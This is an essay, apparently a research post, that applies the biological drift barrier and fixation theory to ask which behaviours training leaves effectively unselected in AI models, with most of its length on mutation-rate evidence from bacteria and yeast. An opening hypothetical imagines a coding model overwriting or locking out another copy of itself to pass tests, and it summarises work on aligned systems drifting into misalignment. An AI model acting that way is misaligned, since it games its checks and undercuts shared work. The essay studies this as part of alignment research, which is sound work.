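# Drift barriers in trained models: which behaviors does training leave effectively unselected?

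## Selection, drift and prediction from goals

The drift barrier is a limit on how far natural selection can refine a trait. As a trait nears its best form, each further improvement adds less to reproductive success, until the gain is smaller than the effect of chance on which organisms reproduce. Past that point, improvements spread or vanish more or less at random. The biologist Michael Lynch proposed the idea in 2010 to explain why mutation rates differ between species. Machine-learning models also get their behavior from many small changes, some of which push steadily toward a goal while others come from random sampling. Training may therefore have a similar limit. It may reach some behaviors so rarely, or reward them so weakly, that it never really determines them.

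Suppose a company trains a coding model on several million programming tasks and rewards it whenever its program passes a set of tests. In use, the model opens a file and finds another copy of itself editing it. It can wait or overwrite the other copy's edits. The model faced this choice a handful of times at most in training, so the training objective is a weak basis for predicting what it will do. That objective would seem to favor overwriting the edits or locking the other copy out, since tests are easiest to pass when nobody else touches the file. But the model might wait because considerate programmers do so in the text it learned from, or overwrite because it overwrites files in general. A second model trained the same way might do something else.

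### Forecasting behavior from a goal

Agential prediction means forecasting what an organism or model will do by treating it as an agent pursuing a goal, such as fitness or reward. Biologists have long made such forecasts, which do not require the organism to have the goal in mind. Wilson's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of the philosopher Samir Okasha's 2018 book of the same name, discusses the example of a cactus. A biologist can treat the spines as the plant's strategy for surviving herbivores, although a cactus plans nothing. Okasha (2022) similarly notes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that a worker honeybee that eats other workers' eggs is only obeying hormonal impulses. The "goal" refers to what the behavior evolved to do.

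Foraging is a clear case where this works. A starling feeding in one patch finds less food per minute as it depletes the patch, but flying to a fresh one takes time. The ecologist Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976) predicts when the bird should leave if its goal is to take in energy as fast as possible. Let g(t) be the food gained after t minutes in a patch, and T the travel time between patches. The long-run rate of gain is g(t)/(T + t), and it peaks where g′(t) = g(t)/(T + t), that is, when the current rate of gain has fallen to the average over travel and feeding time combined. A longer journey lowers that average, so the bird should stay longer. *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons* (Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues, 2026) lists the theorem's other assumptions, including many patches, no predators or competitors, and complete information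 about the environment.

In *Starlings exploiting patches* (Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues, 1990), captive birds earned food by hopping on a perch, and successive rewards came after 1, 3, 7, 14, 28, 54 and 106 hops in total. If travel took as long as 10 hops, the best policy would be to leave after the third reward (3 rewards in the time of 17 hops). If travel took as long as 60 hops, the best policy would be to leave after the fifth (5 rewards in the time of 88 hops). Two earlier experiments, one of them with wild parents collecting mealworms for their nestlings, had kept travel time steady within a session. In both, the theorem accurately predicted how much food the birds took per visit.

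The 1990 experiment fit the theory less well. Cuthill and colleagues randomly mixed long journeys of 60 flights between perches with short ones of five. A bird that maximizes its rate of intake should then respond to the average journey and ignore the last one. The starlings instead took more food after long journeys, which somewhat reduced their overall intake. A second group, given patches that supplied food at a steady rate and then stopped, took equal amounts after both kinds of journey, as the theory requires. Predicting behavior from the goal therefore got the main pattern right but missed the effect of the last journey in the first group.

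Predicting an animal's behavior from a goal assumes that selection shaped the behavior to serve that goal. *Avian prey-dropping behavior. II. American crows and walnuts* (1999) starts from the premise that natural selection should have made complex and demanding foraging tasks efficient. It reports that crows, which crack walnuts by dropping them, dropped harder nuts from greater heights, as a model predicted. For Okasha, treating an organism as an agent requires that its traits evolved because they contributed to its fitness, and that they don't work against one another. Gardner (2019) points out that the optimality approach commits biologists to no view about whether any particular trait is an adaptation. That is true of the approach as a research method, since a biologist can build the model, compare it with the animal and learn from a mismatch. But anyone who has to rely on the prediction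 before seeing the behavior needs some reason to think that selection shaped the trait in question.

Starlings can give up food in exchange for useless information. *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) describes an experiment in which they chose between two keys. One gave food half the time. The other gave food a fifth of the time, but its color showed at once whether food was coming. The birds waited ten seconds either way and could not act on the information. Six starlings came to choose the informative key on 99.9% of trials, giving up 60% of the food they could have had. They kept choosing it even when it gave food on only one trial in ten.

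Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the result by how hunting works in the wild. A predator that knows its prey has escaped drops the chase, so it doesn't spend time waiting for food that will certainly not come. Selection therefore would not have shaped birds to count that waiting time when valuing an option. They inferred this without measuring wild hunts, but a prediction drawn from it held up. When they delayed the informative signal to the end of the ten seconds, starlings almost always chose the key that gave more food. Although selection had not acted on this choice, all six birds made the same mistake, because mechanisms that evolved for other choices carried over.

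### Selection against chance

Fitness is the expected number of offspring an organism will leave. The selection coefficient, s, is the relative fitness advantage or disadvantage of a genetic variant. If s = 0.01, carriers leave on average 101 offspring for every 100 that others leave. Drift is change in the frequency of variants due to chance differences in who reproduces. For example, a storm may kill some carriers of a useful variant, or some carriers of a useless one may happen to raise large broods. Such accidents mostly cancel out in a large population, but in a small one they can spread a variant to every member or eliminate it.

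What counts as small depends on the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealized population that would drift as much as the real one. Ne is usually well below the actual number of individuals. For example, a population that numbers 10, 100, 50, 80, 20 and 500 over six generations has an average size of about 127, but it drifts as much as a constant population of about 31, because most of the drift happens in the generations when the population is small.

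A variant with no effect on fitness is neutral, and one with a very small effect may behave as if it were. *The Case for Junk DNA* gives the usual rule that this happens when s, ignoring its sign, is smaller than 1/Ne. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* reports that selection dominates when Ne times s is far above 10 and drift dominates when it is far below 1, with a mixed zone between. Nearly neutral variants have effects so small, roughly 1/Ne or less, that drift and selection both shape the outcome. For example, if a variant produces one extra offspring in ten thousand, the product is 0.1 in a population with an Ne of 1,000, and the variant's fate is nearly random. In a population with an Ne of ten million, the product is 1,000, and selection determines the variant's fate even though its effect on fitness is the same.

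In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura compared hemoglobin and other proteins across mammals to estimate how fast their genes were changing. The rate was far higher than selection seemed able to drive, and he concluded in *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* that many of the mutations involved "must be neutral ones". In 1973 Tomoko Ohta extended the theory to slightly harmful mutations, as she discusses in an interview with Sridhar (2020), *Revisiting Ohta 1973*. Whether such mutations spread depends on population size, which the strictly neutral theory did not include.

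In 2010, Lynch applied this to the mutation rate, which most organisms would benefit from lowering. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal species?* explains that a variant that adds only a few mutations per generation may harm its carriers too little for selection to remove it from a small population. Species with a larger Ne should therefore have lower mutation rates, other things being equal.

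### How training changes a model

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a score of how wrong the model's outputs are. For a language model, the loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient lists how steeply the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Moving each parameter a little in the direction opposite to its gradient lowers the loss.

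Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would cost too much, so the training program uses a small sample, called a batch. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move per step. Many training programs add weight decay, a slight pull of every parameter toward zero whatever the data. In its simplest form, one step is

new θ = θ − η(g + λθ),

where θ stands for the parameters, η for the learning rate, g for the gradient on the current batch and λ for the strength of weight decay. Because g comes from a sample, it differs from the gradient over all the data, and the random part of the update is gradient noise. It is the obvious candidate for the role that drift plays in biology.

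Large language models are usually trained in stages. Pretraining fits the model to a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and updates make highly rewarded attempts more likely. Each training run also has a random seed, a number that starts the computer's random-number generator and so determines things like the initial parameters and the order of the data. Repeating a run with only the seed changed is about the closest training comes to replaying evolution from the same start.

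### Rare behaviors and weakly rewarded ones

A behavior can get little signal from training because it rarely comes up or because the alternatives score about the same. Let p be the exposure frequency, the share of training examples or episodes in which the behavior is exercised, and let Δ be the difference in loss or reward between two ways of behaving when it comes up. Averaged over training, the advantage of one way over the other is p × Δ, so either factor can make it tiny. For the coding model that finds a copy of itself in the file, p is close to zero, but Δ might be large because a clash could ruin the whole task. For the same model's habit of ending code comments with or without a full stop, p is close to one because it writes comments in nearly every task, but Δ is about zero because the tests pass either way.

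The same product of frequency and strength can come from rare, strong pushes or frequent, weak ones. If a situation occurs once in a million examples and a batch holds a thousand, about one batch in a thousand contains it. That batch may push the parameters strongly in the right direction, but during the next thousand or so, weight decay and updates for other tasks move the same parameters regardless of the effect on the rare case. With the full stops, every batch contains relevant examples, but each pushes so slightly that ordinary differences between examples can outweigh it. A developer can address the rare case by writing more examples of it, but more comments would do little for the full stops until somebody changes what the reward measures.

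Reinforcement learning complicates the count because the model's own choices affect p. Even in a common situation, the model may never try an alternative response. If the coding model always overwrites, no episode records the reward it would have earned by waiting.

A disposition is effectively unselected when noise, starting point or side effects determine its final form, rather than its own effect on loss or reward. Side effects arise because behaviors share parameters. For example, training a model to be careful with one kind of file may make it careful with others, which is called transfer. An effectively unselected disposition can therefore be regular, like the starlings' taste for useless information, and also useful. But it lacks the specific link to the objective that agential prediction relies on.

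### An inference from separate literatures

No published work appears to apply the drift barrier by name to the dispositions of trained models. The application is an inference from population genetics, the theory of training, and experiments mostly designed for other purposes.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) studies a simple network that keeps training after it has reached its minimum loss. Gradient noise makes the parameters fluctuate within a bounded range in directions that raise the loss and diffuse in directions that leave it unchanged. The network's internal response to a stimulus drifts more slowly the more often that stimulus appears. This is close to the effect of exposure we would expect from a drift barrier. But the network is linear and has only two layers, and its internal activity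 drifts while its performance stays stable, so we can't yet infer much about behavior from this result.

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal use "drift" in another sense in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* They suggest that an AI system that starts out aligned, or behaving as its developers intend, will generally lose that property after enough successive modifications, even if each modification selects for alignment by a fixed and unreliable measure. Their argument depends largely on the measure being unreliable, whereas a drift barrier could arise even with a perfect measure if the differences being measured were small enough.

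The broader comparison between evolution and training is common but contested. *Genes did misalignment first*, an essay by an evolutionary biologist, treats natural selection and gradient descent (the step-by-step procedure above) as analogous optimization algorithms. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* describes a difference that matters for drift: a breeder must wait for a helpful mutation, whereas gradient descent adjusts each parameter directly. A slight advantage that would take many generations to arise in a population can start to affect a model at the first step, and its effect may add up over the hundreds of thousands of steps that follow. Training also usually involves a single model rather than a population, so Ne has no literal counterpart. The nearest candidates are batch size and learning rate, which govern how much noise enters at each step and how far it moves the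 parameters.

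## Theory from population genetics: when drift overrides selection

New genetic variants usually start as single copies, and most soon disappear. A few spread until they replace every alternative in the population, which biologists call fixation. Selection refines a trait through a long series of fixations, so the drift barrier depends on how much a small advantage improves a variant's chance of fixation.

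### The chance of fixation

In diploid species, such as humans and starlings, each individual has two copies of most genes. A population of N individuals then has 2N copies, and a new variant begins as one of them. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived its chance of eventual fixation. If each copy adds s to its carrier's fitness, and the actual population size equals Ne, the chance is

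u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ne·s)).

As s approaches zero, u approaches 1/(2Ne), because every copy in the population is equally likely to be the one from which all later copies descend. For a clearly advantageous variant in a large population, u is about 2s. A variant that gives its carriers 1% more offspring therefore has about a 2% chance of spreading to the whole population. Otherwise it dies out, usually while it is still rare.

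Dividing u by the neutral chance shows what selection contributes. For small s the top of the formula is close to 2s, and multiplying by 2Ne gives 4Ne·s / (1 − e^(−4Ne·s)). If S stands for 4Ne·s, then

fixation rate relative to a neutral variant = S / (1 − e^(−S)).

| Size of S | s if Ne = 10,000 | Relative rate, helpful variant | Relative rate, equally harmful variant | Helpful ÷ harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
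| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000025 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.000025 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 2.31 | 0.31 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 4.07 | 0.075 | 55 |
| 10 | 0.00025 | 10.0 | 0.00045 | 22,000 |

The drift barrier is a zone in which selection gradually weakens as S falls, rather than a sharp cutoff. The usual 1/Ne rule puts the boundary at S = 4, where harmful variants still reach fixation 7.5% as often as neutral ones. At S = 1 they do so 58% as often. The zone is fairly narrow, though. A tenfold increase in s, from S = 1 to S = 10, raises the odds in favor of the helpful variant from under 3 to 1 to about 22,000 to 1. These odds equal e^S, which also determines where the barrier lies and how often a population has each genotype in the long run.

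### The drift barrier for the mutation rate

Most mutations that affect fitness reduce it, so a lineage usually does better with fewer of them. Suppose a variant makes the copying of DNA more accurate and so spares each genome ΔU harmful mutations per generation. If each of these would have reduced fitness by c, and would have stayed with the variant for t generations, the variant's advantage is

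s = c × t × ΔU.

The same product gives the disadvantage of a mutator, a variant that raises the mutation rate. *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* applies this reasoning to small gains and losses of DNA, using c = 0.01 and t = 2.

Sexual recombination keeps t this low by reshuffling the parents' chromosomes in every generation. A mutation on a different chromosome from the mutator that caused it has a one-half chance of being inherited with the mutator in the next generation, a one-quarter chance of still being with it in the generation after that, and so on, so t = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Once the two have separated, the mutation's harm no longer adds to selection against the mutator. Without recombination, the mutation would stay with the mutator until selection eliminated it, after about 1/c = 100 generations, and selection against the mutator would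 be fifty times as strong.

*The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* (Beichman, Zhu and Harris, 2024) cites an estimate by Lynch that counts about one generation's worth of new mutations rather than two. The difference matters little here, because selection against mutators in sexual species is weak either way.

Each further improvement in accuracy also gives a smaller advantage than the one before. Suppose every improvement prevents a tenth of the remaining harmful mutations. If a genome acquires U harmful mutations per generation, then ΔU = 0.1 × U, and with the values above, s = 0.002 × U. At U = 1, the next improvement has an advantage of 0.002, which is twenty times 1/Ne in a population with an Ne of 10,000. After about 28 improvements, U has fallen to 0.05 and the next improvement has an advantage of 0.0001, which equals 1/Ne, so the population is at its drift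 barrier. With an Ne of one million, the barrier is at U = 0.0005, so a population a hundred times as large can reach a mutation rate a hundred times lower.

Improvements continue past this point, but harmful changes begin to cancel them. There are more ways to damage a DNA repair system than to improve it, so mutators, which raise the mutation rate, arise more often than variants that lower it. The two kinds reach fixation equally often when e^S equals the ratio of the rates at which they arise. If damaging mutations are ten times as common, the balance is at S = 2.3, and if they are a thousand times as common, it is at S = 6.9. In the example with an Ne of 10,000, these correspond to U of about 0.03 and 0.09. A hundredfold increase in the bias thus moves the barrier only threefold. As Beichman and colleagues describe it, selection lowers the mutation rate when it rises too far above the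 barrier, and drift lets it rise again when it falls below.

In *Evolution of the mutation rate* (2010), Lynch argued that drift, not cell physiology, sets the lower limit on mutation rates. The main alternative is that accuracy takes time or energy, in which case selection would bring the mutation rate to the best compromise. Beichman and colleagues find direct evidence of such a trade-off in RNA viruses, but conclude that energy demands explain little of the variation elsewhere. Unlike the trade-off account, the drift account predicts that the limit depends on Ne, and measured mutation rates in widely separated groups suggest that it does.

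The calculation also assumes that a mutator only adds mutations to offspring. De Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026), in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, point out that it may bring an unrelated benefit, or may endanger its carrier directly by raising the mutation rate in the rest of the body. They also note that long-lived animals tend to have a small Ne, but a variant that adds mutations at a steady rate per year adds more of them per generation in a species that breeds late. If Ne is ten times smaller and generations are ten times longer, S stays the same, so a small population doesn't guarantee a poorly refined trait.

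### How often a population has each genotype

Over a long enough period, a population gains and loses the same improvement many times. *Evolutionary Population Genetics* (2022) uses the resulting long-run distributions to analyze the drift barrier for traits in general. Take two genotypes, A and B, with B fitter by s. The population changes from A to B at a rate equal to the mutation rate in that direction times S/(1 − e^(−S)). It changes back at the reverse mutation rate times the same expression with −S in place of S. In the long run, changes in the two directions must be equally frequent, so

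P(B) / P(A) = (mutation rate A→B / mutation rate B→A) × e^S.

The first factor is the ratio that mutation alone would produce. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, derived the steady-state distribution for a whole family of evolutionary models. For a diploid population and any number of genotypes, it takes the form

P(g) = P₀(g) × e^(4Ne·F(g)) / Z.

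Here P₀(g) is the probability of genotype g under mutation alone, F(g) is the logarithm of its fitness, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. P(g) can mean the share of time one population spends with the genotype or the share of many independent populations that have it at a given moment.

The number in front of Ne depends on how the model treats reproduction and on ploidy, the number of copies of each gene an individual carries. If all individuals reproduce at once and then die, the factor is about 4Ne for diploids, which carry two copies, and 2Ne for haploids, which carry one. In the Moran model, one individual reproduces and one dies at each step. For haploids in this model, *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* gives the factor as N − 1 if birth comes first and N − 2 if death comes first.

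The formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, in which a state with energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), where T is temperature. A system stays near its lowest energy when cold and spreads over many states when hot. Fitness takes the place of negative energy, and Ne takes the place of 1/T. A small population is therefore like a hot system, and drift often carries it away from the fittest genotype.

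The comparison also shows how much the number of genotypes behind a trait matters. Selection acts on traits, and many genotypes may produce the same one. In *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution* (Khatri and Goldstein, 2015), the most probable trait maximizes "free fitness", which is F plus ln(n)/(4Ne), where n is the number of genotypes that produce the trait. If one trait has a thousand times as many genotypes as another and Ne is 10,000, the extra genotypes outweigh a fitness disadvantage of up to about 0.00017 (ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9, divided by 40,000). With an Ne of one million, that limit is a hundred times smaller.

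Vanchurin, Wolf and Koonin doubt that Ne should be treated as the inverse temperature. In *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* (Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues, 2022), they accept the comparison when the environment is constant, but point out that population size is only one source of randomness. Environments also change, and stress can raise the mutation rate. They therefore keep Ne separate from an "evolutionary temperature" that includes every source of randomness.

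Kimura's 1962 paper supports their point. It also covers a variant whose advantage fluctuates randomly between generations, in a population so large that drift hardly matters. If the average advantage is a tenth of the variance and the variant starts at a frequency of 1%, its chance of fixation is only about 3%, whereas with a steady advantage fixation would be almost certain. The formula still holds under its own assumptions despite the objection, but a large Ne doesn't show that selection determined the outcome.

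The distribution also assumes that mutations are rare enough for each to reach fixation or disappear before another arises at the same place in the genome. McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014), in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, give a strict rule of thumb that 8N²μ must be far below one, where μ is the mutation rate at that place. With a μ of one in a hundred million, 8N²μ is 0.08 for a population of 1,000 but 8 for a population of 10,000. According to the paper, fruit flies violate this condition even for stretches of DNA a few letters long. The distribution is therefore most reliable for small populations, where drift is also strongest.

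### When mutation favors the worse state

Suppose a trait has two states, and mutations from the better state to the worse one are ten times as common as mutations back. Under mutation alone, the population would spend one-eleventh of its time in the better state. Selection multiplies the 1-to-10 odds of being in the better state by e^S.

| S | Time in better state, equal mutation rates | Time in better state, mutation favors the worse ten to one |
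|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 | 73% | 21% |
| 2 | 88% | 42% |
| 4 | 98% | 85% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At S = 1, selection favors the better state, but this bias keeps the population in the worse one almost four-fifths of the time. The population spends equal time in the two states only when S reaches 2.3.

At S = 0 the trait has no effect on fitness, but about ten in every eleven independent populations would still share the state that mutation favors. A biologist might mistake this agreement for a sign that the trait has a purpose. Mutation bias determines how often an unselected trait ends up in each state, so anyone who knows the bias can predict the outcome without considering fitness. For agential prediction, this means that a trait's regularity is weak evidence that it serves the organism's goal.

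The composition of bacterial DNA is a real example. DNA has four letters, and the share of G and C varies enormously between species. Mendez, Fritsche and colleagues (2010) report in *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* that most researchers attribute the differences mainly to mutation bias. The differences are largest at the third position of each three-letter codon, where a change between these letters barely affects the encoded protein. Knowing which letters mutation favors in a species would therefore help predict the letters at these positions better than knowing which letters help it survive.

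Mutation bias can also shape traits that affect fitness. Mendez and colleagues simulated the evolution of a gene whose protein had to fold correctly. Mutations toward A and T tended to make the protein more water-repellent, which protected it from unfolding but made it more likely to fold into the wrong shape. In small populations, fitness was highest when mutation favored A and T, in medium-sized ones when it favored G and C, and in large ones when there was little bias. The right bias can thus partly compensate for weak selection. The simulation also fits an existing explanation of why natural proteins are only marginally stable: beyond a certain point, extra stability adds too little fitness to overcome the steady supply of mutations that reduce stability.

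Bias can even determine which of two helpful variants becomes fixed. McCandlish and Stoltzfus show that when helpful mutations arise one at a time, the odds that one becomes fixed before another equal the ratio of their mutation rates times the ratio of their advantages. A variant that arises ten times as often but has half the advantage is therefore five times as likely to become fixed first. The geneticist Ronald Fisher had argued that mutation could not steer evolution in this way, because mutation rates are tiny compared with selection coefficients. Much of the disagreement depends on whether selection has to wait for new mutations, because mutation rates matter much less if a population already contains plenty of both variants. McCandlish and Stoltzfus consider it an open question how often each case occurs in nature.

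### Few genotypes near the peak

Complex traits depend on many positions in the genome, and a population rarely has all of them right. Suppose a trait depends on 100 positions, each with a better and a worse state, equal mutation rates in both directions and S = 4. Each position is in its better state 98% of the time, but all 100 are in their better states together only 16% of the time. Only one sequence has no flaws, while 100 have one flaw and 4,950 have two. Each flawed sequence is less likely than the perfect one, but together they are far more likely, so the population is usually slightly below the maximum.

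Kinney (2026), in *Mount Fuji's stubby peak*, calculated how many sequences lie near maximum fitness when positions differ in importance. In a "Mount Fuji" landscape, every position contributes to fitness independently, so there is a single peak that a population can climb toward from anywhere. Kinney found that the number of sequences grows extremely fast just below the peak and then more slowly, which makes the peak broad and rounded. In the simplest case, the logarithm of the number of sequences rises with the square root of the shortfall in fitness, an exponent of 0.5. The exponent was about 0.40 in two measured examples, a stretch of bacterial DNA that switches genes on and a fragment of a protein. The lower exponent means a rounder peak, which we would expect if many positions have very small effects.

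Kinney's equations also give the average loss of fitness per position. For positions with two possible states, it is π²p₀ / (12β²), where β is 2Ne and p₀ measures how common it is for a position to have almost no effect. The loss falls with the square of Ne because, in a larger population, fewer positions have effects too small for selection to overcome drift, and the effects of those positions are smaller on average.

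For example, suppose the fitness difference between the better and worse state varies evenly across positions from 0 to 0.001. With an Ne of 10,000, about 3.5% of positions would be in the worse state at any time, but in a sequence of 100 positions this would reduce fitness by only about 0.02%. With an Ne of 100,000, about 0.35% of positions would be in the worse state, and the loss of fitness would be a hundred times smaller. An organism can therefore be very close to its maximum fitness even though chance determines many of its details. This calculation assumes that the effect of each position doesn't depend on the state of the others, and the result could be quite different if it did.

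## Evidence from organisms: does population size limit how refined traits become?

Across the tree of life, species with a larger effective population size (Ne) generally have lower mutation rates, as the drift-barrier account predicts. The rate per DNA site per generation ranges from about two in a hundred billion in the single-celled Paramecium to about one in a hundred million in humans, whose Ne is about 5,000 times smaller. Biologists disagree about how much of this pattern is due to drift, and the evidence is much weaker within groups such as mammals.

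### Mutation rates across species

Researchers usually measure a mutation rate by starting many lines from one ancestor and repeatedly restarting each line from a single individual. Ne in these mutation-accumulation lines is often only 10 to 25, so selection removes little except the most harmful mutations. After hundreds or thousands of generations, they sequence the genomes and count the changes. For humans, they instead compare the genomes of parents and children.

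Ne is harder to measure because it reflects a population's size over a long time. Researchers infer it from genetic diversity at silent sites, where a change in the DNA leaves the protein the same. Mutation adds diversity at these sites and drift removes it, so if the changes are neutral, the share of sites that differ between two randomly chosen copies should settle at about 2Ne × μ in haploids and 4Ne × μ in diploids, where μ is the mutation rate per site. In the gut bacterium E. coli, diversity is about 0.071 and μ is about 2 in ten billion, which gives an Ne of about 180 million. In humans, diversity is about 0.001 and μ is about 1.35 in a hundred million, which gives an Ne of about 19,000.

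*Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, by Sung and colleagues, covers seven bacteria and eight eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and yeasts. For each species, they multiplied the rate of insertions and deletions per site by the amount of protein-coding DNA, because selection acts on the total burden of harmful mutations. On a logarithmic scale, Ne accounted for 89% of the variation in this total, or 83% after correcting for how closely the species are related. Among single-celled species alone, it accounted for 66%. These species all divide once per generation, so the number of cell divisions can't explain the differences between them.

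In these data, a hundredfold increase in Ne went with a mutation rate about 29 times lower, whereas the simplest version of the theory predicts a rate 100 times lower.

Wielgoss, Van Dyken and Velicer (2024), in *Mutation Rate and Effective Population Size of the Model Cooperative Bacterium*, found a similar pattern for substitutions, which are changes of a single DNA letter. They followed 46 lines of the predatory soil bacterium Myxococcus xanthus for 396 days. Its mutation rate was among the highest known for free-living bacteria, and its Ne of about ten million was below average. Across 21 bacterial species, Ne accounted for 82% of the variation in the mutation rate per site, while genome size accounted for 19%.

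In these correlations, errors in measuring the mutation rate look like support for the theory, because researchers calculate Ne by dividing diversity by that rate. If they report twice the true rate for a species, they will also report half its true Ne. Sung and colleagues reduced this problem by testing insertions and deletions while using only substitutions to calculate Ne. They also estimated that measurement error was far too small to produce the correlation.

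In the same data, diversity varies about 200-fold and the substitution rate about 700-fold, so much of the variation in calculated Ne comes from the mutation rate. Even perfect measurements could give a misleading slope if diversity is a poor guide to long-term drift. Liu and Zhang (2021), in *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, point out that selection may reduce diversity at silent sites, especially in large populations. They also note that species with a small Ne tend to have more functional DNA, which raises their total mutation rate even if the rate per site stays the same.

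Most studies measure the mutation rate of only one or a few genotypes per species, so the measured rate may not be typical of the species either. *Intraspecific Variation in Microsatellite Mutation Profiles in Daphnia magna* reports that short, repeated stretches of DNA mutate very differently in water fleas from Finland, Germany and Israel.

### An experiment with bacteria

Experimenters can set Ne directly. In *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* (2022), Wei, Ho and colleagues, including Lynch, studied 22 populations of E. coli that had evolved for 1,000 days. Each tube held about ten billion cells when full. In three of the treatments, the researchers transferred a tenth, a ten-thousandth or a ten-millionth of the culture to fresh food every day, so the smallest populations restarted from about 1,000 cells.

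In every treatment, some populations began with normal bacteria and others with a strain that lacked mismatch repair, a system that corrects DNA copying errors. This strain's substitution rate was about 70 times the normal rate. At the end, the researchers measured the mutation rates of two clones from each population in new accumulation lines.

| Share transferred daily | Ne | Generations in 1,000 days | Substitution rate, normal start | Substitution rate, start without mismatch repair |
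|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.5 billion | 3,300 | no significant change | no significant change |
| 1/10,000 | 7.5 million | 13,300 | up 1.3-fold | down 17% |
| 1/10,000,000 | 1,300 | 23,300 | up 1.5-fold | down 42% |

In the smallest populations, the normal strain's mutation rate rose and that of the strain without mismatch repair fell, as a drift barrier would predict. Without recombination, an improvement that prevents a tenth of harmful mutations has an advantage of about 0.1 × U, where U is the number of harmful mutations per genome per generation. The barrier is the value of U at which this advantage equals 1/Ne. That value is 10/Ne, or about 0.008 for an Ne of 1,300. If every substitution in protein-coding DNA were harmful, the normal strain would have started with a U of about 0.0014, below the barrier, and the strain without mismatch repair with about 0.09, well above it.

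The middle treatment fits less well. Its barrier would be at about 0.000001, so drift shouldn't have raised the normal strain's rate. Among populations without mismatch repair, the rate also fell most where Ne was smallest and selection should have been weakest. Those populations went through seven times as many generations as the largest ones, so the experiment can't separate the effects of time and Ne.

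The largest changes had another cause. In a fourth treatment, the bacteria received fresh food only every ten days. Substitution rates in the populations with a normal start rose to an average of 121 times the ancestral rate over 1,000 days, or only about 330 generations. Wei and colleagues detected mutators in four populations after 59 to 99 generations. When the bacteria waited 100 days for food, mutation rates rose only modestly, even though Ne was probably lower. Wei and colleagues therefore attribute the surge mainly to hitchhiking, in which a mutator produces a helpful mutation and selection spreads both, even though the mutator's usual effect is harmful.

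Two of the four populations independently lost the same six DNA letters from a repeated stretch of a mismatch-repair gene. Copying slips are common in repeats. In M. xanthus, Wielgoss and colleagues found that mutations in some repeats occurred up to 820 times as often per site as other insertions and deletions. Mutation bias therefore probably helps explain why the two populations, which faced the same selection, acquired the same deletion.

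### Repair in layers

The bacteria without mismatch repair could not regain the missing gene, yet some evolved lower mutation rates. Wei and colleagues infer that other systems for copying and repairing DNA had room to improve. For example, a change in the enzyme that copies DNA can make up for the loss of some repair genes. But after 23,300 generations, the smallest populations still had about 40 times the normal substitution rate.

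One explanation for why selection had not already improved the other systems is that it acts on the total number of errors rather than on each system separately. Suppose the copying enzyme makes one error in ten million letters and repair misses one error in a hundred, so one letter in a billion ends up wrong. A variant that makes copying 10% less accurate adds one mutation per ten billion letters. If repair improves to miss only one error in a thousand, the same variant adds one mutation per hundred billion letters, and selection against it is ten times weaker. Copying can then deteriorate until the total error rate is back near the barrier.

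Knowing the goal and Ne may therefore help a biologist predict the total error rate, but not how accurate each system will be. Two species could reach the same total, one with accurate copying and poor repair and the other with the reverse. A system's inaccuracy also doesn't show that selection has always ignored it, because it may have worked well before another system made its accuracy less important.

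### The challenge from yeast

Liu and Zhang reasoned that if a species is at its drift barrier, removing selection should usually raise its mutation rate, because most of the easy ways to lower it have already been used. They started 96 lines of yeast from a strain without the mismatch-repair gene MSH2, so mutations accumulated faster. After about 1,500 generations with an Ne of around 10, they restored the gene where they could and measured mutation rates in 44 lines.

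Mutation rates were significantly higher than the ancestor's in 19 lines and significantly lower in 13. All 13 decreases were at least 40%, and ten were at least 50%. Liu and Zhang also found that deleting a single gene, PSP2, reduced the mutation rate by 42%. Mutations could therefore easily produce large reductions in the rate, which we would not expect at a drift barrier.

They next looked at seven natural strains of yeast. The variance in the strains' mutation rates was at least 540 times lower than expected without selection, based on the accumulation lines. Separate calculations indicated that selection acted against both decreases and increases in the rate. Such stabilizing selection keeps a trait near an intermediate value, whereas in the drift-barrier account, selection always favors lower rates.

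Liu and Zhang also calculated drift barriers for nine species, and every observed mutation rate was higher than its barrier. In baker's yeast (Saccharomyces cerevisiae), the barrier was 0.0000005 substitutions per functional genome per generation and the observed rate was 0.0017, over 3,000 times higher. They treated yeast as asexual because it rarely reproduces sexually in the wild, but even with their most generous formula for sexual species, its observed rate would be about 11 times the barrier. In humans, the observed rate was about 19 times the barrier.

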